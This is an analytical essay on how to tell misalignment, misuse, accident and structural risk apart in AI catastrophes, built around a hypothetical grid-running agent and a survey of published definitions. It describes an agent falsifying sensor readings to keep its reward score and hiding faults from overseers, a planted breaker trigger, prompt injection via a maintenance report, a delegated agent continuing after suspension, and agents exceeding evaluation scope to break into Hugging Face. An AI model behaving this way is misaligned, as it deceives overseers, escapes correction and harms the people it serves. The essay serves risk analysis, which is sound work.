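# Telling misalignment, misuse and accident apart in AI catastrophes

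## What the labels mean and why the line matters

An AI catastrophe is a very large disaster in which an AI system plays a central part. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or a severe disruption of the global political and social order, as examples of the scale. No AI disaster of that size has happened, so researchers mostly study scenarios, which they usually sort by cause. A person may use an AI system to do harm, or somebody may make an error. An AI system may pursue an aim that nobody gave it, or many systems may interact with disastrous results although none of them did anything wrong on its own. People who ask how likely AI is to "go wrong" often have only one of these causes in mind, and published estimates of the risk differ partly because forecasters draw the lines between causes in different places.

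### One blackout, four causes

Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions by itself in pursuit of a goal, runs a large electricity grid. It opens and closes breakers and decides which power stations run. One winter evening the grid collapses, and the blackout spreads across a continent and lasts for months. The developer trained the agent, the operator deploys it, and the user gives it instructions. For simplicity, the engineer at the control desk is both operator and user.

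In one version, the sabotage, the operator wants the collapse. He orders the agent to disconnect the biggest power stations at peak demand, and the agent does so.

In another, the operator wants to keep the power on but makes a typing error, entering the safe load of a transmission line as 2,100 megawatts instead of 1,200. The agent has no reason to doubt the number, so it overloads the line. The line fails, and the neighbouring lines fail after it.

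Or perhaps nobody at the desk did anything wrong. During training, the developer rewarded the agent for a high reliability score, which was based on sensor readings, and the agent learned to pursue the score itself. It discovers that it can keep the score high by altering the readings from failing equipment, so repair crews go out far too late. This report calls this case the falsified readings.

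Finally, in a scenario called the reserve run, a dozen firms each run an agent that trades reserve power, the spare capacity that keeps a grid in balance. Every agent follows its own firm's rules. Then a price swing gives them all the same reason to withdraw their reserves, they do so in the same minute, and the grid has nothing left to balance itself with.

The sabotage is misuse, meaning that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The typing error is an accident in the everyday sense, harm that no person wanted. The falsified readings are misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts on aims or dispositions that the people it answers to did not intend. The reserve run is an example of structural risk, harm that comes from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single one at fault.

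The definition of misalignment leaves open whose wishes count, and the developer, the operator and the public may want different things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), measures both misuse and misalignment against what the developer intended. That is a natural choice for a developer, but it is less helpful if the developer is planning sabotage.

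"Alignment" on its own is also ambiguous. The agent in the sabotage has what researchers call intent alignment, meaning that it tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good for anybody else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which they mean future agents with general intelligence) poses catastrophic risks, and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans.

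A misaligned takeover is one kind of misalignment catastrophe, in which AI systems gain lasting control of civilisation in pursuit of aims people did not intend. The agent that falsified its readings wrecked a grid to improve a number, but people would still have been running the world when the power came back, however badly damaged it was. The same blackout would be part of a takeover if the agent had caused it to disable the people who could switch it off, and had then succeeded in ruling without them. So an estimate of how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe should be at least as high as an estimate for misaligned takeover, and possibly much higher.

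### Loss of control is an outcome

"Loss of control" names an outcome, though news reports often use it as if it were a fifth cause. The Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that a United Nations panel of scientists describes it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That description doesn't cover how the situation came about, so all four blackouts could fit it. The saboteur may have changed the passwords, so his colleagues cannot override his instructions. After the typing error, the agent may act faster than anybody can find the wrong digit. The agent with the falsified readings has left its own overseers unable to see what is happening, and in the reserve run no one has a switch that stops all dozen agents.

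The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes misalignment from loss of control. The summary of its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes capable agents with goals that conflict with human intentions as "one possible route" to loss of control. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026), a Eurasia Review opinion piece on military systems, does not consider motive. In its example, an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The operator's screen confirms the suspension, yet a second agent, to which the system had handed part of the work, goes on making changes by way of other software. A bug, an intruder or an agent evading shutdown could cause this. In any of these cases, control of that operation has failed by the article's standard, because accountable people could not stop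 the actions in the time they had.

Other writers use "loss of control" less precisely. Shah and colleagues list loss of human control next to cyber offence as a concrete domain of risk, though they decided not to sort risks by domain. They also include "unintended, active loss of control" in misalignment. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks, alongside cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These uses aren't wrong, but a probability of "loss of control" cannot be used as a probability of misalignment until its author says which routes to the outcome count.

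### How the word "accident" changed

Much of the confusion in older writing comes from one word. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They sorted the problems by where the design process went wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

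- The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess might disable its own vision, which is an example of reward hacking (getting the reward by a trick that defeats its purpose). Or it might knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean, and nothing in the objective mentions vases.
- The designer may know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often, so that the robot extrapolates badly from a few samples. It cannot ask the office staff about every stray object before throwing it out.
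- The objective may be right and the robot's knowledge too poor. It experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

The robot that disables its vision is doing what the grid agent did to its sensors. Researchers now call this misalignment, but in 2016 they called it an accident, a term that also covered much else. Amodei and colleagues even counted a superintelligent agent with a misspecified objective as an extreme scenario within the public discussion of accidents. An old estimate of "accident risk" from AI may therefore include the risk of takeover.

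In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse as the prevailing approach, but thought it was incomplete. Both perspectives tend to focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either a person misusing the system or the system behaving in an unintended way, and then ask how to change that one agent's behaviour. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective because such a change would often leave the level of risk about the same. One of their examples is the First World War. On a prominent but contested reading, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways contributed to the war's outbreak and scope by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, even though nobody misused the trains and they did not malfunction.

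Their main AI example has the same shape. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, a state with purely defensive motives might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve a single autonomous weapon, and AI would still have raised the chance of it. (Zwetsloot and Dafoe present this as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.)

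They offered structure as a third way of looking at events, to use together with the other two. Later writers turned it into a category. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, reserve "structural risks" for harms from multi-agent dynamics that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. What was an observation about many situations in 2019 is now used to decide which harms belong in the category.

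The same paper divides the old "accident" category in two. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to the harm. Their example of a mistake also involves a power grid, where an agent overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The distinction was arguably already visible in the 2016 examples, since the robot that blinds itself has a wrong objective and the robot with the wet mop doesn't know about electricity.

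The older senses are still in use. Chin, for example, describes the usual division by intent as one between accident and misuse. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, instead list the main causes as misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. They treat accidents as an amplifier that makes all three more likely and more severe, as competitive pressure and corporate indifference do.

A tally of "accidents" and "misalignment incidents" could put the same event in either column, depending on the vocabulary used. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses the case under the heading of misalignment and notes that no human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by the Hindustan Times, describes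 the actions as unintended and as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation, which in the language of 2016 would make the event a clear accident. But the two descriptions agree about the facts, at least as far as they go.

### Three uses for a classification

People sort catastrophes for at least three reasons: to choose a remedy, to assign blame, and to divide the probability of catastrophe among different causes. Where to draw the line can depend on the reason, which is fairly easy to see in the grid.

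For someone choosing a remedy, two scenarios belong together if the same measures would prevent both. Shah and colleagues say they drew their areas this way. Chin also matches measures to intent, with customer checks and disruption of malicious use for deliberate harm, and better accountability and failure analysis for harm that isn't deliberate. On the grid, vetting staff helps against the sabotage, a data-entry screen that rejects impossible loads helps against the typing error, and independent meters would have exposed the falsified readings. The reserve run probably needs new market rules. But a mechanical interlock that prevents too many breakers from opening at once might stop the sabotage and also help against a misaligned agent, so the engineer who installs it doesn't need to tell the two apart.

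In other cases, the distinction matters a great deal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they also hold that some approaches could in principle avoid this. Suppose one blackout happens because an agent falsified sensor readings, and another because a saboteur used an agent to cause it. The developer responds to the first by training the next agent to follow its operator's wishes much more faithfully. If that works, the agent stops tampering with sensors, but it also becomes more useful to the saboteur. Anyone who files both blackouts under "dangerous agent" will miss that preventing the first kind can make the second more likely.

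A search for blame that stops at the last causal step, such as a car's failure to brake, can miss the human decisions behind it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first pointed to brittle vision systems. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned that system off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

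The same goes for the blackouts. The engineer made the typing error, but perhaps the utility had halved his training and the vendor had skipped the check on impossible values to ship sooner. A court can't do much to the agent that falsified the readings, so it would look at the developer that chose such an easily gamed score and the utility that never installed a second set of meters. Both blackouts may well count as carelessness when assigning blame (some writers object to the word "accident" because it seems to excuse this), even though they need very different remedies.

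Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post quoted by the Hindustan Times. His next sentence concerns alignment, which suggests where he thinks the danger lies, but the figure covers every route to that outcome. To work out misalignment's share of such a figure, each scenario must go into exactly one category, or the overlaps need a category of their own. Most classifications don't promise this. Shah and colleagues describe their areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and Grey and Segerie expect most real-world risks to combine several causes. That is fine for a list of things to guard against, since safeguards from two areas can be applied at once, but overlaps are counted twice when the categories are added up. Say a forecaster imagines 100 catastrophic blackouts and finds deliberate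 human harm in 40 of them, an agent's unintended aims in 45, ordinary error in 20 and harmful interaction in 15. These add up to 120 because 20 of the blackouts have two causes each. If all 20 involve misalignment, its share is anywhere from 25% to 45%, depending on how the forecaster chooses to classify them.

A current official definition shows that a distinction drawn for one purpose may not suit another. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute and two US security agencies, defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The falsified readings clearly qualify. The sabotage does not, because the operator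 ordered it. The reserve run does not seem to qualify either, because every agent stayed within its limits.

In another version of the blackout, a stranger hides a command in a maintenance report, and the agent obeys it on reading the report. This is called prompt injection, and NIST, NSA and CISA count the resulting actions as instructed. That makes sense for a response team, which has an intruder to find. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* (2026) supports the general idea, arguing that a malicious person directing a tool, an agent exceeding its task and a model giving a wrong answer are different failures, too often lumped together as "AI gone rogue", and that they may need different investigations even when the visible result looks similar. But Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance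 leaves victims dangerously exposed, and a hospital without power has the same needs whoever gave the instruction. The definition is also incomplete as a rule for dividing up probability. It excludes the stranger's blackout from misalignment, which is defensible, but it has no separate categories for the typing error or the reserve run.

What share of AI risk is due to misaligned takeover is a question of the third sort, about dividing a probability. Three steps have to be completed, in order, before there are definite probabilities to add up. The first is to find a test for misalignment that two people could apply to the same scenario and get the same result. The second is to apply that test to cases where intuitions differ: an agent that obeys a malicious person, an agent that obeys a mistaken person, and harm that many cooperating systems cause together. The third is to set a separate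 rule for scenarios in which a human and an AI system are both at fault.

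## Choosing a test for misalignment

A good test for misalignment would lead two people who read the same account of a catastrophe to classify it the same way, even if they disagreed about how likely it was. Researchers have proposed at least four tests. One depends on who wanted the disaster, another on what the developer intended, a third on whether the fault lay in the AI system's objectives, and a fourth on what would have happened with a different AI, or a different human, in the same position. All four would probably give the same result for an AI that seized power for itself against everybody's wishes, but they give different results for more ordinary disasters, including some versions of the blackout.

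### Who wanted the outcome

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a common way of sorting AI disasters. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, the people in power did not want it, but an error caused it.

These definitions are close to the way people already judge each other. If a guest dies of poisoning, a court cares a great deal whether the cook wanted him dead. The definitions also make it easy to classify the sabotage, where the operator wanted the blackout, and the typing error, where nobody did.

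The case of the falsified readings is harder to classify. The agent altered them to keep its score up and had no particular interest in a blackout. A literal reading of the definition of misalignment excludes this case, because the AI did not want the bad outcome. Since nobody wanted it, the blackout would count as an accident. The same is true of many of the scenarios that worry researchers most, in which an AI harms people only because they are in the way of something else.

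Grace probably didn't mean the word so literally, since she subtitled the piece "whose values are manifest?" On a looser reading, a disaster is misalignment if it came about in the service of the AI's aims, which does cover the falsified readings. But this reading is harder to apply, because most outcomes serve several parties' aims to some degree.

The three definitions also mention different groups of people: those involved, the creators, and those in power. When these groups want different things, a single disaster can fit two definitions or none. The reserve run seems to fit none, since nobody wanted it and it is hard to find an error.

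Grace doubts that the concepts help much with specific scenarios. She argues that outcomes come from many choices driven by different values, so it may not make sense to trace an outcome to one party's values. In her example, a businessman buys a profitable AI knowing it will make the distant future worse, and the outcome requires both his misuse and the AI's misalignment.

### What the developer intended

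Shah and colleagues rely on what the developer intended and what the AI system knew. In full, their four areas of risk are as follows:

- In misuse, a user intentionally uses the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. "Using" includes modifying or deploying the system as well as giving it instructions.
- In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
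- In a mistake, a short sequence of the system's outputs directly causes harm, but the system did not know that it would, and the user did not ask for it.
- Structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends, and that no change to a single party would have prevented. Their causes also develop slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to respond.

A lot depends on "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define through the reasons for the harm. An AI system's behaviour is misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for "intrinsic" reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so the factor must be present somewhere in the system or its training process. It is enough that an engineer could train a probe, a small program that detects the factor from the system's internal activity, even if the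 system couldn't put the factor into words.

An "extrinsic" reason lies in the system's surroundings. In their example, an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. The joke is a mistake because the harm depends on a fact the system did not have. They would generally also call it a mistake if a system designed a new compound without knowing that the compound had destructive properties.

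This wide sense of knowing has a practical purpose. If misalignment depends only on what is inside the system and its training, a developer can look for it by examining the model, without studying every place where somebody might deploy it. Shah and colleagues argue that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and endorsed only outputs that deserved it. The other three areas require looking at the wider situation.

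This definition also makes misalignment a very large category. One of their examples is a system that rejects too many loan applications from minority groups because part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. Another is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In an experiment they cite, users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it, and the model's verdict agreed with theirs 80% of the time. The model "knows" about such a bias in roughly the way a person has unconscious prejudices.

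So the same word covers a skewed lending model and an AI that hides its plans to take over. Shah and colleagues say that cases in this category vary greatly in likelihood and severity, and this is fine for their purposes. But anyone who treats a probability of "misalignment" in this sense as a probability of takeover will overestimate the risk.

The boundary between misalignment and mistakes is also less firm than the funeral example suggests. Shah and colleagues classify it as a mistake when an AI system fails to recognise a sarcastic remark and passes it on as serious advice, such as adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. But the system had the remark as input. If a probe could detect the sarcasm from the model's internal activity, then the sarcasm was a factor the system could in principle predict, and the advice would arguably be misalignment. Until someone trained such a probe,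 careful people could disagree about how to classify the case.

Sometimes the evidence is more direct. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called the Hugging Face break-in a "misalignment incident". One of the agents stated that the attack was "outside intended scope", and then that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. If those statements reflect what drove the agent, it acted knowingly even in the everyday sense.

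A malicious developer is a bigger problem for the scheme, because the case fits none of its four areas. Suppose the company that trained the grid agent wants the blackout, and has trained the agent to open all the breakers on a certain date. This is neither misuse nor misalignment, because both require harm that goes against the developer's intent. It isn't a mistake, because the agent is doing what it was trained to do. And it isn't structural, because the company could have prevented it just by changing its mind.

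This omission is understandable in a paper about one developer's safety measures, since a company can't protect the world from itself by restricting access to its own model. Shah and colleagues also don't claim that their areas are exclusive or exhaustive. In one of their examples, a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers, which is both misuse and misalignment. But the gap could be serious for somebody dividing up the total risk, because some of the organisations able to build very dangerous AI are states with enemies. One of the many schemes that Chin surveys is based on accountability and has separate categories for weaponization by criminals and by states.

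### A fault in the objectives

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also starts with designers' intentions, but asks why the system departed from them. He defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically because of problems with an AI system's objectives.

For example, a designer might want an AI to make money on the stock market, but the AI might lose money because it misjudged whether a share would rise. It was trying to do what the designer wanted and failed, so its behaviour was unintended but not misaligned. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and ordinary failure to an employee giving a bad presentation.

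Distinguishing misalignment from mistakes helps predict how risks will change as AI systems become more capable. Shah and colleagues think making systems more capable is a major part of reducing mistakes. But an AI with the wrong objective may simply become better at pursuing it.

Carlsmith also gives a grid example. An AI system is supposed to send electricity to two towns, but a problem with its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. He calls this behavior misaligned and possibly quite harmful, but not a threat to the whole future, because the system isn't trying to gain power (by hacking into more computers, say) or to resist removal. His argument about existential risk, and his probability estimate for it, cover only misaligned power-seeking. The falsified readings are mostly like the storm case, although hiding faults from the overseers also makes it harder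 for them to correct the agent. Whether hiding the faults was an attempt to keep power depends on why the agent did it.

The weak point is the phrase "because of problems with objectives". Carlsmith admits he has no rigorous account of when unintended behaviour comes from bad objectives rather than something else, and he doubts the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. Even in the stock-market example, the AI was in a sense trying to do something the designer didn't want, because the designer would have preferred it to try to lose money, given its false belief about the share. Calling the AI aligned requires a common-sense reading of what the designer intended overall.

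"Unintended" is tricky too. A designer might not want a system to seek power, think it quite likely will, and deploy it anyway. Carlsmith counts the resulting behaviour as unintended, but concedes that this is not particularly principled. If expected behaviour counted as intended, though, a company could make its AI "aligned" just by predicting its harmful behaviour in advance.

This test defines misalignment more narrowly than Shah and colleagues do. The biased lending model may be trying to predict who will repay but have learned a false association, in which case the problem is arguably competence. Sycophancy looks more like a faulty objective if training rewarded the model for pleasing its raters. Somebody would need to know quite a lot about how each model works to be sure of either diagnosis.

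Carlsmith's definition, however, gives the same result for malicious developers. If an AI that cares only about making paper clips builds a second AI that also tries to maximise them, he counts the second as fully aligned with the first, whatever happens to everybody else. The agent trained to open its breakers on a certain date is likewise doing what its designers intend. Carlsmith recognises that designers may have bad intentions, and treats this as part of a broader challenge, "making AI go well", most of which he leaves aside.

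### Replacing one party at a time

The counterfactual test builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point that changing one agent's behaviour often leaves the risk about the same. It does not depend on what the AI system "knew" or "wanted". People worried about misuse imagine changing a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, while those worried about accidents imagine a more patient, competent or cautious engineer.

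We can turn this into a test by asking whether the catastrophe would still have happened if a competent and well-meaning AI had replaced the real one and everything else had stayed the same. We then put the original AI back, replace the human instead, and ask again.

If replacing the AI would have prevented the catastrophe but replacing the human would not, the cause lies with the AI. If only replacing the human would have prevented it, it was misuse or human error, depending on what the person was trying to do. If either replacement would have been enough, the human and the AI both contributed. If neither alone would have prevented it, the cause is usually structural. The exception is when the human and the AI each do enough to cause the catastrophe independently. For example, if a saboteur cuts the power lines on the same night that an agent's falsified readings would have brought down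 the grid, preventing the blackout requires replacing both.

Imagining a "competent and well-meaning" replacement changes both the AI's competence and its aims, and it is better to change them separately. The first step is to imagine replacing the AI with one that is exactly as capable but has the aims its operator wanted. If that would have prevented the disaster, the original was misaligned. If only a more capable replacement would have prevented it, the original made a mistake. An equally poor stock-picker with perfect intentions would have bought the same bad share, so this test classifies Carlsmith's trader as incompetent, and we don't have to work out what it was trying to do.

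Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, give a formal version of the comparison. They start with a model of how the causes in a situation lead to an outcome. An action *a* is blameworthy for a bad outcome, compared with a reference action *a′*, to the extent that it raises the outcome's probability:

δ(*a*, *a′*) = max{0, P(outcome given *a*) − P(outcome given *a′*)}

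Suppose the grid has a 30% chance of collapsing this winter under the agent with the falsified readings, and would have a 2% chance under an equally capable agent with the intended aims. Then δ for the agent is 0.28. If replacing the engineer with a better one who saw the same false readings would only reduce the chance to 29%, δ for the engineer is 0.01. Measuring δ as a difference in probability is helpful because real replacements seldom prevent a disaster for certain.

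The formula's result also depends heavily on the choice of *a′*, the replacement agent. Almost any disaster is avoidable if the replacement is good enough. An all-knowing agent would have recognised 2,100 megawatts as a typing error, and perhaps guessed the saboteur's plans. By that standard, almost every blackout would be the AI's fault. So the replacement should have only the information that was available at the time.

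Qi and colleagues face a similar choice in systems where an AI is supposed to refer doubtful cases to a human. If the AI decides a case on its own and gets it wrong, they hold the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism responsible, even when the human would have made the same error. They reason that a responsible AI should always consider asking. This seems sensible for assigning responsibility, but in such cases the AI's failure to ask does not raise the probability of disaster, because asking would not have changed the outcome.

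The test should also treat developers separately, replacing them only if they meant to cause the harm. The grid agent would not have learned to falsify its readings if a more skilful developer had trained it, and much the same is true of nearly every misaligned AI. A test that replaced unskilled developers with skilled ones would therefore classify nearly all misalignment as human error. It is more useful to count poor training as a cause of misalignment.

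*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides some evidence about how people use counterfactuals like these without training. Its 162 participants read a story in which a user and an AI cause bank accounts to be hacked. In one version, the user orders the AI to make money by hacking the accounts. In another, the user only asks for money and the AI decides to hack. In the third, the AI chooses both the goal and the means because it is seeking influence. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several questions.

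When the AI was following orders, participants blamed the user more than the AI (87 against 47) and also saw the user as more of a cause (82 against 62). But their estimates of how likely the theft would have been without each party's contribution did not differ significantly between the two. This makes sense, because the theft needed both someone to order it and something to carry it out.

The result is a reason to choose carefully what to imagine. Carro and Lagnado asked about the *absence* of each party. Without the AI, most AI catastrophes would not happen, including every case of misuse that depends on AI. Imagining a decent AI in its place is more informative, because it shows whether the actual AI made things worse than a decent one would have.

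Carro and Lagnado's other results suggest that blame is a poor guide to which category a catastrophe belongs in. Participants rated the AI about equally causal whether it had chosen only the means (80) or had also chosen to seek power (78), although the second case is much closer to a takeover. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants consistently judged a human more causal than an AI that had done the same thing.

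### Whose intention counts

Shah and colleagues and Carlsmith both judge whether an AI system is misaligned by comparing it with what the people who made it wanted. A test could use other people's wishes instead, and the counterfactual test must also specify whose wishes count, since a "well-meaning" AI has to mean well towards somebody. Suppose four parties have a stake in the grid agent: the company that trained it, the utility that deploys it, the engineer at the desk, and the public.

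- If the user's intention counts, the agent that obeys a rogue engineer is aligned, however much the utility would have hated the order. But an agent that refuses him because the utility told it to is misaligned, which seems backwards.
- If the operator's intention counts, the agent that obeys the rogue engineer may be misaligned, since the utility never wanted an agent that would wreck the grid for anyone who happened to be sitting there. If the utility's own board orders the sabotage, the agent that obeys is aligned again.
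- If the developer's intention counts, the agent trained to open its breakers on a certain date is aligned, even though the utility bought it in good faith. By any of the other three standards it is misaligned.
- If society's intention counts, all of these obedient agents are misaligned, because the public wanted the power to stay on.

The last option would nearly eliminate misuse as a separate category, since any AI that knowingly helped a criminal would be misaligned. It would also remove much of the tension that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, because an AI aligned with society would refuse to help bad users. The practical problem would remain, since the only change would be that far fewer AI systems count as aligned.

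*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relationship between the AI, the user, the developer and society. On this view, an AI is misaligned when it favours one party at another's expense, for instance by manipulating a user to serve the developer's goals. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), drawing on work by Gabriel and Keeling, points out that standard accounts of alignment have tended to leave out AI that advances its developer's interests at its users' expense. It proposes judging such systems by the duties of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who must act loyally for people who depend on them.

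*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines misalignment as divergence from the intended objectives or constraints "relevant to deployment", and misuse as harmful human purposes that a system may follow accurately. Under this definition, the operator's wishes probably come first in most cases, though a developer's usage rules could also be relevant constraints. Grey and Segerie classify harms by who or what is primarily responsible, and describe misalignment as harm that arises despite good human intentions. That description fits the falsified readings, but it fits poorly when an AI built by criminals turns on them and on everyone else.

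Großmann objects to the idea of a fixed target. He argues that human values conflict and change, and that AI systems may themselves change them. This objection is strongest against the view that society's intention counts, because on many questions society has no single intention. It matters less for catastrophes, because hardly anybody wants a continent to go without electricity for months.

His more useful point is that people should settle what "intention" means before a disaster happens. It can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the person would have endorsed. If nobody chooses one of these meanings in advance, almost any harm can be described afterwards as unintended, and "misalignment" can refer to whatever went wrong. He compares this to negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time. A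 forecaster should likewise write down whose intention counts, and in which sense, before looking at any scenarios.

Many scenarios count as misalignment whichever test is chosen. The falsified readings went against the wishes of the developer, the utility, the engineer and the public, and a takeover by an AI that nobody wanted in charge would also go against everyone's wishes. Counting only scenarios where the AI acts against every party's intentions comes close to a strict count, the smallest set that a defensible definition of misalignment would include. Adding scenarios where the AI acts against at least one party's intentions comes nearer to a broad count, the largest such set.

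### The four blackouts under the four tests

The table assumes that the developer and the public want the power to stay on. The engineer at the desk is both operator and user, as in the original story.

| Blackout | Who wanted it | Developer's intent | Fault in the objectives | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Misuse | Misuse | Not misalignment, unless the designers meant the agent to refuse | Misuse; also misalignment, if a well-meaning agent would refuse |
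| Typing error | Accident | Mistake | Not misalignment | Human error |
| Falsified readings | Accident on a literal reading, misalignment on a loose one | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Reserve run | No clear place | Structural risk, perhaps also mistakes | Not misalignment | Structural risk |

Under all four tests, the typing error is not misalignment, but the tests describe it differently. Under Shah and colleagues' test, it is the AI system's mistake, because the agent didn't know the figure was wrong when it produced the harmful output. Under the counterfactual test, it is the human's mistake, because a replacement agent with the same information would have overloaded the same line, while a more careful engineer would have typed 1,200. If the agent had the correct rating in another file, a more capable agent might have caught the error, and the mistake would then be both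 the human's and the AI's.

The falsified readings count as misalignment under every test except the definitions Grace describes, taken literally. That is a good reason not to take them literally, since a test that excludes an agent deceiving its overseers to protect a score will exclude most of what researchers mean by "misalignment".

In the reserve run, nobody wanted the collapse and no agent had a faulty objective. Replacing one agent, or one firm's manager, would leave eleven others withdrawing their reserves in the same minute, so the cause is structural by the counterfactual test. It fits the structural category in Shah and colleagues' scheme less clearly. They expect structural causes to develop slowly, and this collapse took a minute. Each agent also produced a short sequence of outputs without knowing what it would lead to, which sounds like a mistake. But the market rules that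 gave every agent the same reason to withdraw had presumably been in place for much longer, so "structural" seems the better description.

The counterfactual test is probably the best of the four for dividing up the probability of catastrophe. It gives a result for every blackout, it can account for malicious developers, and it doesn't require anyone to settle what an AI system knows. It does require guesses about events that never happened. Two forecasters may guess differently, but they can see where they differ by comparing the replacement each had in mind and the probability each gave it. Carlsmith's distinction is still needed to explain why an AI that is merely bad at its job should not count as misaligned. This is why the replacement should have the original's abilities and differ only in its aims.

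The sabotage is the one blackout where this is not enough, because the result depends on what "well-meaning" means. If a well-meaning agent is one that tries to do what its operator wants, the replacement opens the breakers just as the original did, and the blackout is misuse alone. If it must also care about the people who depend on the grid, the replacement refuses and there is no blackout, so the original agent's willingness to obey is a cause as well. Carlsmith's test leaves the same uncertainty. If the designers trained the agent to refuse destructive orders and it recognised this one and obeyed anyway, its objectives were presumably at fault, but if they simply wanted an obedient agent, it behaved as they intended.

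## When an AI carries out a malicious human's orders

When a saboteur orders the grid agent to disconnect the biggest power stations and the agent obeys, the saboteur has misused it. Whether the agent is also at fault is harder to say, and depends partly on who gave the order. Similarly, a bank clerk who empties the safe for a stranger has done something different from one who empties it on her manager's orders.

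Suppose the developer trained the agent to refuse any order that would black out the grid. Four kinds of people could still use it to cause a blackout:

- An outside user, such as a factory manager who buys power through the agent, talks it into disconnecting the power stations. The utility and the developer had both forbidden this.
- The operator gives the order. The utility's own board wants the blackout, and the agent complies despite its training.
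- The developer never meant the refusals seriously. It secretly trained the agent to open its breakers on a certain date, and sold it to a utility that suspected nothing.
- A state forces the developer to train the refusals out of the agent, and then gives the order itself.

| Who gives the order | Who wanted it | Developer's intent | Fault in the objectives | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
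| Outside user | Misuse | Misuse; also misalignment, if the agent knew it was causing harm | Misalignment if the agent recognised the harm, but not if the user tricked it | Misuse and misalignment, unless the user would have tricked a well-meaning agent too |
| Operator | Misuse | As for the outside user | As for the outside user | Misuse; also misalignment, if a well-meaning agent must keep to the developer's rules |
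| Developer | Misuse | No category | Not misalignment | Misuse |
| State | Misuse | Unclear, because the developer acted under duress | Not misalignment | Misuse |

Someone wanted the blackout in every case, so asking who wanted it can't distinguish an agent that the factory manager fooled from one that fully understood him and went ahead anyway.

Only the counterfactual test gives different results for the user and the operator. An agent with the aims the utility wanted would refuse the factory manager and obey the board, so the real agent made things worse only when it obeyed the factory manager. A forecaster who thinks the developer's rules should also bind the board will find the agent at fault in both cases.

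Replacing the malicious developer with an honest one would have prevented that blackout, and so would replacing the agent with one that had the aims the utility thought it was buying. Both are therefore to blame under a literal reading of the counterfactual test. But the agent has its destructive aim only because the developer wanted the blackout and planted that aim, so blaming the agent separately would count the same malice twice. It seems better to treat a deliberately planted aim as belonging to the person who planted it.

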